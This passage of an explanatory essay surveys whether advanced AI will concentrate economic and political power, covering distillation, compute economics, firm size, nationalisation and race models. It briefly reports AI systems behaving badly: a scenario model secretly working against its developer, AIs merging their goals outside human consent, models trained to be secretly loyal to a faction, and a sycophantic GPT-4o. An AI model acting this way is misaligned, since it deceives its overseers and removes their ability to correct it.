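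The remaining route is to train on a rival's outputs, often called distillation. The follower sends a leading model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. It pays for the answers but not for the research behind them. In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Google has complained that an actor prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to draw out the model's reasoning, according to Fast Company Middle East.

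The method needs little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to pass on much of the ability of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The method works less well when the model being trained is smaller. R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition maths problems. One of Alibaba's Qwen models, which uses nearly the same number of parameters per token as R1, scored 72.6% after training on R1's outputs. The smallest model trained this way scored 28.9%.

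Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold, but not tenfold. A threefold reduction would explain the four-month lag almost exactly, but the match is weak evidence because the underlying rates are very uncertain and some of the measured tenfold yearly progress may itself come from training on other models' outputs.

Benchmarks probably also overstate followers' abilities. Developers can train for a well-known test, and models trained on another model's outputs seem especially likely to do better on tests than elsewhere. Cloutier and colleagues report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 may outscore Anthropic's Fable 5 on their own combined measure, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

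If distillation is the main reason for short lags, followers are less independent than they look. Distillation can bring them close to the frontier but not past it, and it works only while the leader sells access to its models.

### Slow returns to compute

Even without cheaper training, Goldstein and Salib argue, a follower would be nearly as good as the leader, because capability rises so slowly with compute. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, worked this idea out in full. They compared a developer that multiplies its training budget by about 3.6 every year with one that spends $1,000 on each model for ever. Both benefit equally from better chips and methods. The measure is loss, a model's average error in predicting text, which falls towards a floor as compute *C* rises:

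loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

The big spender pulls ahead at first. With these figures, its lead peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero, because the big spender has little error left to remove.

A year later, the same group found that the result depends on how performance is measured. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) proved that followers always converge with leaders on a measure that has a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. On a measure without a maximum, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows very slowly.

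They imagine two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants each piece to be right. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so this engineer eventually sees little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task. By the formula above, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute. If errors occur independently at each step, a model with half the error rate can finish a task twice as long with the same chance of success. A leader with ten times a follower's compute can then handle tasks about 1.4 times as long, and that ratio never shrinks, however good both models become.

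Fogelson and colleagues expect "concentration in some areas; diffusion in others." That seems a better reading of slow returns than Goldstein and Salib's. Followers should do well in jobs that need only an adequate model, like sorting invoices. Where customers always want longer or harder tasks done, the leader can keep an edge as long as it outspends the others.

This argument is also in some tension with the one from reinforcement learning. The formula describes how well models predict a fixed body of human text. Goldstein and Salib say elsewhere that training models to predict such text no longer drives progress, and Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their result holds for models that learn from their own attempts at problems.

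### Built environments instead of user data

The move to reinforcement learning weakens the case that the developer with the most users will pull ahead of its rivals. Goldstein and Salib add that user data can even do harm. In April 2025 OpenAI had to deal with a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. They take this as a sign that too much training on people's preferences makes a model less useful. They accept that data from people could matter again. For instance, a model learning an electrician's work might have to watch a person on video and direct their hands.

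Schrepel and Pentland had reached a more qualified view before reasoning models existed. They thought a general chatbot would improve with use, but with diminishing returns. Models adapted to one industry or one person would benefit less from a large user base, so more of them could survive. But they warned that an early lead could turn into lasting dominance even if rivals' models became equally good.

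The environments that replaced user data are a large sunk cost of the kind Sutton described. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions on data, including these environments.

### Whether some market power pays for innovation

Goldstein and Salib think it might be a good thing if a few developers did gain market power. They draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for work on growth through innovation. Innovation is greatest at a level of competition somewhere between the extremes, because a firm that faces no competition has little reason to improve its product, while a firm whose rivals immediately copy everything can't recover what it spent.

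They suggest AI may already be near that point. About four developers at the frontier can earn high profits for a few months before followers compete those profits away, and the leaders then have to build something better. Price controls or a regulated monopoly would interrupt this cycle, so they recommend doing nothing for now, even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly.

The argument depends on the length of the lag, and nobody knows what length is right. If followers catch up after four months instead of twelve, a leader has a third of the time to earn back training costs that rise every year. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took half as long to catch up in each successive era. If that continues, leaders might cut their spending or look for ways to keep followers out.

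### What could keep followers out

The simplest way for a leader to keep its lead is to withhold its strongest models or offer them only to selected customers. Followers could then no longer train on those models' outputs, and at the rates above their lag would return from about four months to about seven. They might also take longer to find out that a new method works. The leader would lose sales, which limits how long a company that depends on revenue or investors could keep this up.

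Open-weight releases could also stop. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the open models people discuss now all come from China, whereas they once nearly always came from Meta. Mark Zuckerberg argued in a 2024 essay that open models were the way forward, but Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was available only as a service, although the company said it planned to offer open versions eventually. Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success.

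A follower that stops releasing its models openly still competes, so the number of independent developers need not fall. But customers would lose the option of running a recent model without its maker's permission, and smaller developers would lose a free starting point. Models already released would remain available but would be dated within a year or so.

A lag of a few months might also come to matter more. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Axios reports, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. The two comparisons measure different things, and a follower can be close on average even if it lags in the capability that matters most.

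If AI speeds up AI research, the effect on followers depends on who gets the faster methods. Suppose methods improve a hundredfold a year instead of tenfold. If everyone benefits, the lag of a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute falls from seven months to about four. If only the leader benefits, after a year the follower is as far behind as if it had a hundredth of the leader's compute. Its lag has grown only from seven months to about nine, because the leader's recent progress has been so fast, but at its own pace the follower would need 14 months to reach the leader's present level. A steady lag in months would therefore be poor evidence that the race was still close. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the gains from AI speeding up research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

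The calculation also holds the follower's share of compute fixed, although Goldstein and Salib agree that the markets for chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated than the market for models. If a supplier's refusal to sell or an export ban cut a follower's share from a tenth to a hundredth, its lag would eventually double from seven months to 14. Chinese developers already face US export controls and a shortage of advanced domestic chips. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu AI, has said that the gap with the United States may actually be widening.

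Goldstein and Salib describe how AI might look in 2045 if they are right about competition. World output has grown to $672 trillion, and four leading AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only 1% of it as profit. Almost all the gains go to the rest of society, unless a company elsewhere in the supply chain has enough market power to take them. Low margins would protect customers, but the four companies, which Goldstein and Salib themselves call "immensely powerful", would still supply about 6% of world output.

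## The view that AI will remove the limits on how large a firm can grow

Each of the four AI companies in Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045 would be a record size relative to the world economy. Hadshar (2025) notes in *Extreme power concentration* that no company today earns as much as 1% of world output. Some writers expect firms to grow much larger still. Their argument is about a later period, when AI does most of the work inside a company, so it is consistent with hard competition among AI developers today. They think firms could then grow larger because AI workers may be easier to organise in large numbers than people are.

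### Why firms stop growing

The economist Frank Knight observed in 1933 that the chance of monopoly profit gives every firm a reason to keep expanding. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) therefore ask why one big firm doesn't produce everything.

Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) gives the best-known explanation of what limits a firm's size. Buying in every task is expensive because a business has to find suppliers, negotiate prices and write contracts. Inside a firm, as the business school IMD puts it, a manager simply tells an employee what to do. But managing people also costs money. Every's *ai is transforming the nature of the firm* summarises Coase's rule that a firm expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

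Part of the internal cost comes from conflicting aims. Employees may care more about an easier job or a bigger department than about the firm's profit, so the firm pays for supervision and still gets some bad decisions. Another part comes from managers' limited knowledge. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that nobody could plan an economy from the centre, because much of what planners need to know is local and soon out of date, such as which lorry is about to leave half empty. A head office has the same problem on a smaller scale.

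### Workers who are copies of one system

The computer engineer Wei Dai applied this reasoning to AI in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Larger companies are more efficient in many industries, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, which limits how large companies grow. If every worker were a copy of one AGI loyal to the chief executive, the copies would have no reason to shirk, hide information or compete for promotion, and nearly all the costs of conflicting aims would disappear.

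A toy model shows how much this could matter. A firm has *n* workers, human or AI, who each produce the same amount. It pays a fixed cost *F* every year, for research and software, say. Dealing with each colleague costs every worker *c*, so coordination costs the firm about *cn*² in total. Overhead per worker is then

F/n + cn.

As the firm grows, the first part falls and the second part rises. Overhead is lowest when *n* = √(*F*/*c*). The table assumes a fixed cost of $100 million.

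| Coordination cost per worker for every 1,000 colleagues | Best number of workers | Overhead per worker at that size | Overhead per worker if the firm stays at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| $10 | 100,000 | $2,000 | $10,100 |
| 10 cents | 1 million | $200 | $10,001 |
| Nothing | No limit | Approaches zero | $10,000 |

Cutting the coordination cost a hundredfold makes the best firm size ten times as large. If the cost per worker stops rising with size, there is no best size, because a larger firm always has lower overhead per worker.

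As with training costs, though, the advantage of being larger shrinks as the firm grows. With free coordination, growing from 10,000 workers to 100,000 saves $9,000 per worker, but growing from 1 million to 10 million saves only $90. For one firm to take over, growth would have to keep bringing large advantages. Research budgets that rise with the market, as in Sutton's theory, might have that effect. Hadfield and Koh suggest another possibility: AI agents produce training data as they work, and the firm copies each improvement to all its agents. They think these gains could continue long after people would have stopped learning from more data.

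Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found Dai's argument compelling but thought it left out the cost of communication. In Shah's experience, large companies had plans too big and complicated for anyone to follow, even employees who shared the company's aims. Dai replied that a company with loyal managers could run its divisions almost as separate businesses, with the chief executive stepping in only when coordination would bring a clear gain. In the model, each worker would then deal mainly with colleagues in one division, so the coordination cost per worker would no longer depend on the size of the whole firm.

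Shah came to agree that conflicting aims were the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had said that even workers with identical values might coordinate badly.

### Moving local knowledge to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) addresses Hayek's problem of local knowledge, whereas Dai's argument deals with conflicting aims. In the paper's example, each manager in a chain of cafés has learned what the neighbourhood likes. If managers can't pass this knowledge on, having them own their cafés is more efficient, because they then keep the benefit of what they learned even if they later leave the chain. AI weakens this case for local ownership by turning sales records, conversations and habits into data that headquarters can hold.

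Headquarters also has to be able to use the data. Suppose a chain has *N* cafés and headquarters can process information from *K* of them. Let λ be the number of times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters runs the cafés together, and α the fraction of its ordinary value that the effort would have without headquarters. If the cafés are alike, central ownership is certain to be more efficient when

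λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

With 100 cafés, an α of one half and a headquarters that can handle only ten cafés, coordination has to make each manager's effort about 15 times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership is more efficient. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.5 times. Central ownership can be more efficient even below these thresholds, for example if headquarters' own investment matters a great deal.

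Older technology has already centralized some decisions. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of US retail sales and employment fell from about half to a third. That fits the theory, but American retail still had many competing chains after those 30 years of improving information technology.

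Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge can also move away from the centre. Franchises rely for much of their success on headquarters' expertise in areas such as marketing and supply chains. A restaurant owner with advanced AI could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but expect central control to prevail wherever the parts of a business depend heavily on one another.

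Goldfarb's argument depends on AI reaching many people on reasonable terms, and Goldfarb says that competing models would limit developers' power to centralise. It is a good argument that AI won't create giant restaurant chains, but it assumes there will be several AI developers, so it can't be used as evidence for that.

### A company with no human staff

Dwarkesh Patel described what such a company might look like in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), though he was only 25% sure that this was roughly right. He developed the idea with help from Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, whose work with Barnett supports the case for dispersed power.

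Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central model would send out specialised copies and absorb what they learn. Google might spend $100 billion a year on computing for the central model alone, since one good decision could be worth billions. Human firms struggle to preserve their own culture, let alone copy it, but a successful automated firm could reproduce itself by duplicating whole teams that work well and using them in other industries.

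This is a problem for the argument for dispersed power, which expects developers to sell AI to other businesses. Patel asks why a company that can copy any kind of worker would pay another firm's markup when it could do the work itself. By the same reasoning, a developer might become an insurer instead of selling AI to one. It would still need licences, customers and enough chips to run the copies, so selling may remain the easier business for a long time. But automation could be broad and still leave a few developers owning much of what they automate.

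Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which this change comes suddenly. Firms specialise because keeping many different skills in one organisation is expensive. As AI lowers that cost and makes the same skills useful in more industries, the economy shifts abruptly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate almost everywhere. If that is right, it is hard to predict consolidation from the state of competition today. Hadfield and Koh add that large firms don't necessarily have market power. Five very large firms that each sold insurance, software and shoes could compete fiercely in all three markets.

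Patel doesn't think a single "gigafirm" is inevitable either. A firm's internal plans need an outside check, which profits and losses now provide, and a company that grows too large may lose track of what customers want. Shah had raised a similar concern with Dai, who answered that each division could keep its own accounts and close if it lost money. That works while there are outside firms to compare the division with. But Shah pointed out that if a division has become the only supplier in its field, the company has no other supplier to turn to, even if the division is inefficient.

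### AI systems that merge by agreement

Copies of one system start with the same aims. In *trade or merge?* (2008), Dai had proposed a way for AIs with different aims to become one. Two corporations that want to cooperate can trade, which means bargaining and enforcing contracts for as long as they do business. Or they can merge and put up with the conflicting aims inside a larger company. Two AIs might avoid both costs by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals,

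U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂,

and giving it everything they own. Each of the original AIs would have to check only once, during construction, that the new one will pursue the agreed goal. Since merged AIs could merge again, Dai thought that any society of AIs might voluntarily become a singleton, a world with one decision-maker at the top.

The argument about merging needs much stronger assumptions than the one about copies. Copies don't need explicit goals, as long as they all obey the same person. A merger requires goals precise enough to average, and Hadfield and Koh cite research that disputes whether today's language models have stable preferences. AIs that couldn't merge might instead agree to rewrite their own goals, with a trusted third party to enforce the deal. Dai noted that this process could stop once only two large groups remained, because there would be no third party to enforce a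 deal between them.

Human control is another obstacle, because an AI that obeys its company can't merge with a rival's AI unless both companies consent. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai observed that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't. Dai saw this as a competitive disadvantage for controllable AI, but it may be an advantage for anyone who wants several independent developers.

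Nick Bostrom discussed both mechanisms in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that an AI with loyal parts could avoid much of the inefficiency of human organisations and would have "no disgruntled employees ready to be poached by competitors". If a leading developer were automated, its competitors would therefore lose one of the ways they now learn its methods, which is hiring its staff.

Bostrom also argued that a world with several powers after advanced AI arrives could still unify later. A second technological leap, for instance from digital copies of human brains to more capable artificial minds, might give one power a decisive lead. Groups of identical, mutually loyal minds might outgrow ordinary organisations. Or the powers might unite by treaty to avoid wars and arms races, if AI made compliance easier to verify.

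### Whether larger firms would mean one dominant firm

Coase's rule compares two costs, and AI may reduce both. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that if AI agents make it cheaper to find suppliers, negotiate and enforce agreements, the efficient firm may shrink, though not evenly across all its activities. *Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, adds that companies now keep some work in-house to protect their secrets, and would have less reason to do so if AI could uncover those secrets anyway. However, *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that buying work from outside agents can leave it unclear who is responsible for the result.

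Dai replies that easier communication doesn't remove conflicts of interest. Suppose a product costs $50 to make, and one buyer values it at $100 and another at $70. A seller that has to set a single price will choose $100, because one sale at that price earns $50, while two sales at $70 would earn $40. A trade worth $20 with the second buyer therefore never happens. The seller can't solve this by asking buyers what they would pay, because they would all give a low figure. Two divisions with the same aims could tell each other truthfully what the product is worth to them.

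This is an advantage for the larger firm, but AI may reduce it. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents might be able to read each other's source code and make commitments that people can't. Separate companies could then get some of the benefits of a merger by contract, though they would give up some of their independence.

Copies of the same AI also make the same mistakes. Suppose each of ten businesses has a 1% chance of a ruinous error each year. If the errors are independent, all ten will practically never fail together. If copies of the same AI run the businesses in similar situations, all ten could fail together about once a century. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but in the second no business is left to take over the work. Hadfield and Koh cite as a warning the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading probably worsened a market fall that wiped out about $1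 trillion in 15 minutes.

Dai expects copies to specialise while keeping their shared aims. Specialising would make some of their errors differ, but a flaw in the original could still affect every copy. Splitting up the firm wouldn't help much if the resulting companies kept renting the same model. Shared errors are therefore a stronger argument for having several developers than for having smaller firms.

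Even if firms grow very large, one actor may not end up in charge. In the discussion of *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing Hadshar's profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, a reader said that Dai's argument was the most important one about economic dominance that the profile had left out. Hadshar doubted that economies of scale would continue without limit, and replied that they would produce extreme concentration only alongside a large gap in capability. If many countries had similarly powerful AI and all found that a single system worked best, each could adopt one, and no country would dominate.

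Hadshar's reply is convincing about dominance, but it allows a great deal of consolidation, since one giant organisation in each major country would leave only a handful of independent actors worldwide. Dai's exchange with Shah also suggests that a gap might open between countries with equally good AI, because the first to reorganise would grow faster. This gap matters more when growth is fast. An economy growing at 12% a year takes about 39 years to double its size relative to one growing at 10%, so the slower country has plenty of time to copy the faster one. Carl Shulman, whom Dai quotes, considered economies that double in weeks. If one doubled every four weeks and another every five, the first would double its relative size in 20 weeks.

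Governments could also forbid firms to grow too large. Shah pointed out that companies already want to merge and that the law often stops them. Dai thought merger law might not apply when monopolies in different industries merge, since this needn't reduce competition in either industry. Such a merger would also leave the HHI unchanged, because no firm's share of any single market would change. A company that expands by copying its workers might not need to merge with anyone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list other rules that could keep decisions dispersed, including professional licences, requirements for human oversight and limits on pooling data.

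More fundamentally, Dai doubted whether countries would keep such rules. Limiting company size sacrifices little output while giant companies are inefficient, but it would sacrifice much more if they were the most productive way to organise an economy. Dai expected countries that kept the limits to fall behind in wealth and influence. Shah replied that, without a war, a less efficient country survives, and its voters may prefer to keep power dispersed. Dai conceded that political resistance would persist in some countries and called the old enthusiasm for Soviet planning a "cautionary tale" about predicting the future from theory. Shah worried less about companies, which existing institutions restrain, than about a government that used AI to centralise the economy after the people had lost effective control of the government.

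## The view that governments will merge the developers, and the case for keeping several

Besides limiting the size of AI companies, governments could take charge of their work and combine it in one project. Some forecasters expect the United States and China to do so within a few years. Whether they should is a separate question, since a harmful merger could still be likely and a desirable one could be politically impossible.

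### Forecasts of a national project

The best-known forecast of a merger is in *IV. The Project* (2024), part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that a US government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading developers would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

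Aschenbrenner bases his forecast on how governments have behaved in past emergencies. In early March 2020 New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of national output. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. The physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort began more than two years after Einstein's 1939 letter to the president. Aschenbrenner expects AI to cause a similar shock, perhaps when a model helps novices make a biological weapon or when officials discover Chinese spies inside the leading developers. He thinks officials would then see superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, as a decisive weapon and wouldn't leave it to a start-up.

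Aschenbrenner calls this main claim "not normative, but descriptive", but he spends much of the essay arguing that the project is necessary. He says that private companies couldn't stop Chinese intelligence from stealing a model's parameters, that chief executives shouldn't command what amounts to a weapon, and that competing companies might rush through the most dangerous period. The risk of rushing is a reason to have fewer developers, but the other two arguments are reasons for government control, which could extend to several companies. He even suggests that the developers' relationship with the Defense Department might resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which are still separate companies.

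A congressional advisory body soon turned the idea into a formal proposal. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report, which recommended that the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give the project a "DX" rating, which puts a defence programme's orders ahead of others. Despite the name, the proposal would not merge the companies, and spreading contracts across several of them might keep more in business.

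Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The Manhattan Project was easier to start in one respect, because it didn't have to absorb companies already selling its product. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) considers Chinese penetration of every frontier developer almost certain, but it also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

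*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI developers merge in both the United States and China. It was offered as a prediction rather than a recommendation. China moves first. In mid-2026, with about 12% of the world's AI compute, it begins to nationalise AI research around a fictional company, DeepCent. The DeepCent group soon uses almost half of China's compute, or about 6% of the world total, and over 80% of the country's new chips go to a single site. By August 2027 China's share of world compute has slipped to 10%, but DeepCent uses nearly all of it.

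In the more hopeful of *AI 2027*'s two endings, the American merger comes in November 2027. The leading US developer, OpenBrain, discovers that its best model has been working against it. The company returns to a safer but weaker model and loses its lead over China. The president then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, to shut down the AGI projects of the five next-largest US companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. The other companies' leaders go along with this in return for a place in the project. A committee of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president, runs it.

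In this scenario, the merger allows for caution because OpenBrain uses its rivals' chips to make up for the time it spent on safety. It is uncertain how much of a lead pooled chips would provide. The scenario's dates are also already in doubt, because neither government had publicly merged its leading developers by December 2026. That is weak evidence against the general forecast that governments will merge them. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in late 2025 that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed either.

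American politicians and executives now openly discuss government ownership of AI developers. In June 2026 Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" them, Fortune (2026) reported. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues for nationalization, and the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against it. But ownership and merger are separate steps, since a government could buy OpenAI and Anthropic and keep them apart, or combine their research without buying either. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies.

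### Why government involvement need not mean a merger

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argue in an appendix to *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* that centralisation is plausible but not inevitable.

One reason people give for thinking a merger into one project inevitable is economies of scale. Hadshar and Davidson reply that if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. This ignores the price war that near-identical models could set off. Their stronger argument is that rising costs reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. They also mention competition law, but that is little obstacle to a merger that the government itself organises.

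Another reason is that the first developer to automate its own research might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would centralise everything without a merger. Hadshar and Davidson propose ways to limit this risk. A government could oversee how the leader trains and uses its models, and require it to sell cheap access to versions close to its best. It could also make the leader sell rivals the parameters of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute (which counts both chips and better methods) of its best one. At the rates of progress assumed earlier for followers, this rule would keep rivals about seven months behind. Such rules could work only if a government wanted several developers and acted before the leader became too powerful to regulate.

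The last reason is national security. Hadshar and Davidson agree that the US government will want to be heavily involved in AGI, but point out that it can do this through defence contracts and public–private partnerships, without merging the developers. This is the main weakness in Aschenbrenner's forecast. There is good evidence that governments step in when a technology becomes vital to defence, but they have often done so while buying from several companies.

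### Why more competitors can mean less caution

A government might still be right to merge the developers if competition makes them careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how that could happen.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

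Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, and that all the teams start with the same level of safety. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if this team wins, which happens one time in *n*. The teams therefore keep cutting until *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

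s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if that figure is above 1. Adding teams lowers *s* because each team is less likely to win, and so bears less of the cost of its own risk-taking.

The result also depends on what the teams know. The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to two cases. In the first, the teams hate to lose and can gain a lot by cutting corners (*e* = 1, μ = 2). In the second, they mind losing less and skill matters more (*e* = 0.5, μ = 5).

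| What each team knows | Chance of disaster in the first case, with two teams | First case, five teams | Second case, two teams | Second case, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but in the second case, if each team knows only its own capability, adding teams lowers the risk from 3% to 1%. This is because only weak teams take risks there, and a weak team is less likely to win a larger race. Armstrong and colleagues regard this as a special case and recommend encouraging teams to merge.

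That advice depends on the model's assumption that the first AI settles everything and second place is worth nothing. If a follower can match the leader within months and still make money, losing matters less, which has the same effect as a lower *e*. The model also assumes that cutting precautions always makes a team faster, although customers may prefer a safer product. Finally, it counts any AI that works as a success, whoever controls it, so it leaves out any harm from having just one team in charge.

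### Slowing the race without a merger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares racing with a rule that sets the same pace for every developer. It models the period between AI that automates the programming side of AI research and AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. In the model, three racing developers take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 6%.

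Competition is the main reason for the difference. A racing developer improves its chance of leading the market but counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. It will accept another month's delay only if the delay reduces the danger by 33 times as much as the three developers would require if they chose a pace together. The number of competitors also matters.

| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
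|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three under a common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, where both are assumptions. The rule without a limit on delay would leave just 0.06% of compute for making models more capable, which is close to stopping altogether. The comparison between arrangements is more useful than the percentages, and it suggests that a shared limit could achieve much of what people hope to get from a merger, as long as it binds everyone, while one developer slowing down alone achieves much less.

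The step from three developers to two in the table also differs from a merger. Gan keeps each developer's compute fixed, so removing a developer removes its chips. In a real merger, the combined developer would get those chips and could go faster.

Developers might hold back even without a binding rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and would both lose their profits in a disaster. Both firms race when the danger of getting ahead of safety research is low. When it is high, the firms slow down to let safety catch up in the only equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study. In between, either outcome can last, so expectations matter. The two-player game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar pattern. If each player must choose between always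 and never taking risks, both take them when the chance of losing everything is below about 52%, and neither does when it is above about 92%.

These results offer limited comfort, because restraint becomes reliable only at very high levels of danger, and firms have to recognise the danger in time and see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, whereas Armstrong and colleagues find that information usually makes a race more dangerous. The findings differ because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so they can use the information only to judge how much risk they need to take to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up, which makes speeding up less attractive.

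### What a single project would do to racing, power and security

Hadshar and Davidson consider how a single project would affect racing, the concentration of power and the security of the models. They expect it to reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much. Regulation could slow separate developers too, and teams inside one project might still compete. Rivalry can also improve safety, since companies have reasons to expose faults in each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

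Merging the developers could either ease or intensify the race between the United States and China. Pooling Western compute might give the US a longer lead, and so more time to pause when the technology becomes dangerous. But China might respond by pooling its own compute, possibly faster, or by trying to slow the US down with a blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A large government project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. And if politicians had justified the project as the way to beat China, they might find it hard to stop and use the lead for safety.

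Hadshar and Davidson are confident that merging the developers would concentrate power. A single Western project would have more resources than any one of several separate projects, and no Western rival with the expertise to notice and expose wrongdoing. It would be under less pressure to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would probably also work more closely with the government, because a president can give more attention to one project than to five. At worst, a small group could use the project to seize power, perhaps by training its models to be secretly loyal to that group, which would be harder to hide if there were several developers.

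How much power a single project would concentrate depends partly on its rules. The government could limit the project's political activity, for example, or have private companies sell its models. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these rules would last. A company with competitors has to sell good products to survive, but a single project would do so only as long as the people who control it chose to.

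The security case for a single project is mixed. It would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the intelligence agencies, but it would also be a more valuable target and might provoke more serious attacks before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to guard than several smaller developers would. Instead of merging the companies, a government could provide or require strong security at each one. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that models would be harder to steal from a single project, but that thieves would try harder. They think centralisation is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the resources and would have an even stronger motive.

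So they expect a single project to reduce racing among Western developers and concentrate power further, but can't say how large either effect would be. They don't know whether it would be better or worse for security and the race with China. Their tentative judgement against centralisation therefore rests mainly on the concentration of power.

The case for a merger depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a fifth but add five percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 10% should then oppose the merger, because it would remove only two points of that risk, while someone who puts it at 50% should support it, because it would remove ten. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%,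 lower than many people do. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

### Designs for a shared project

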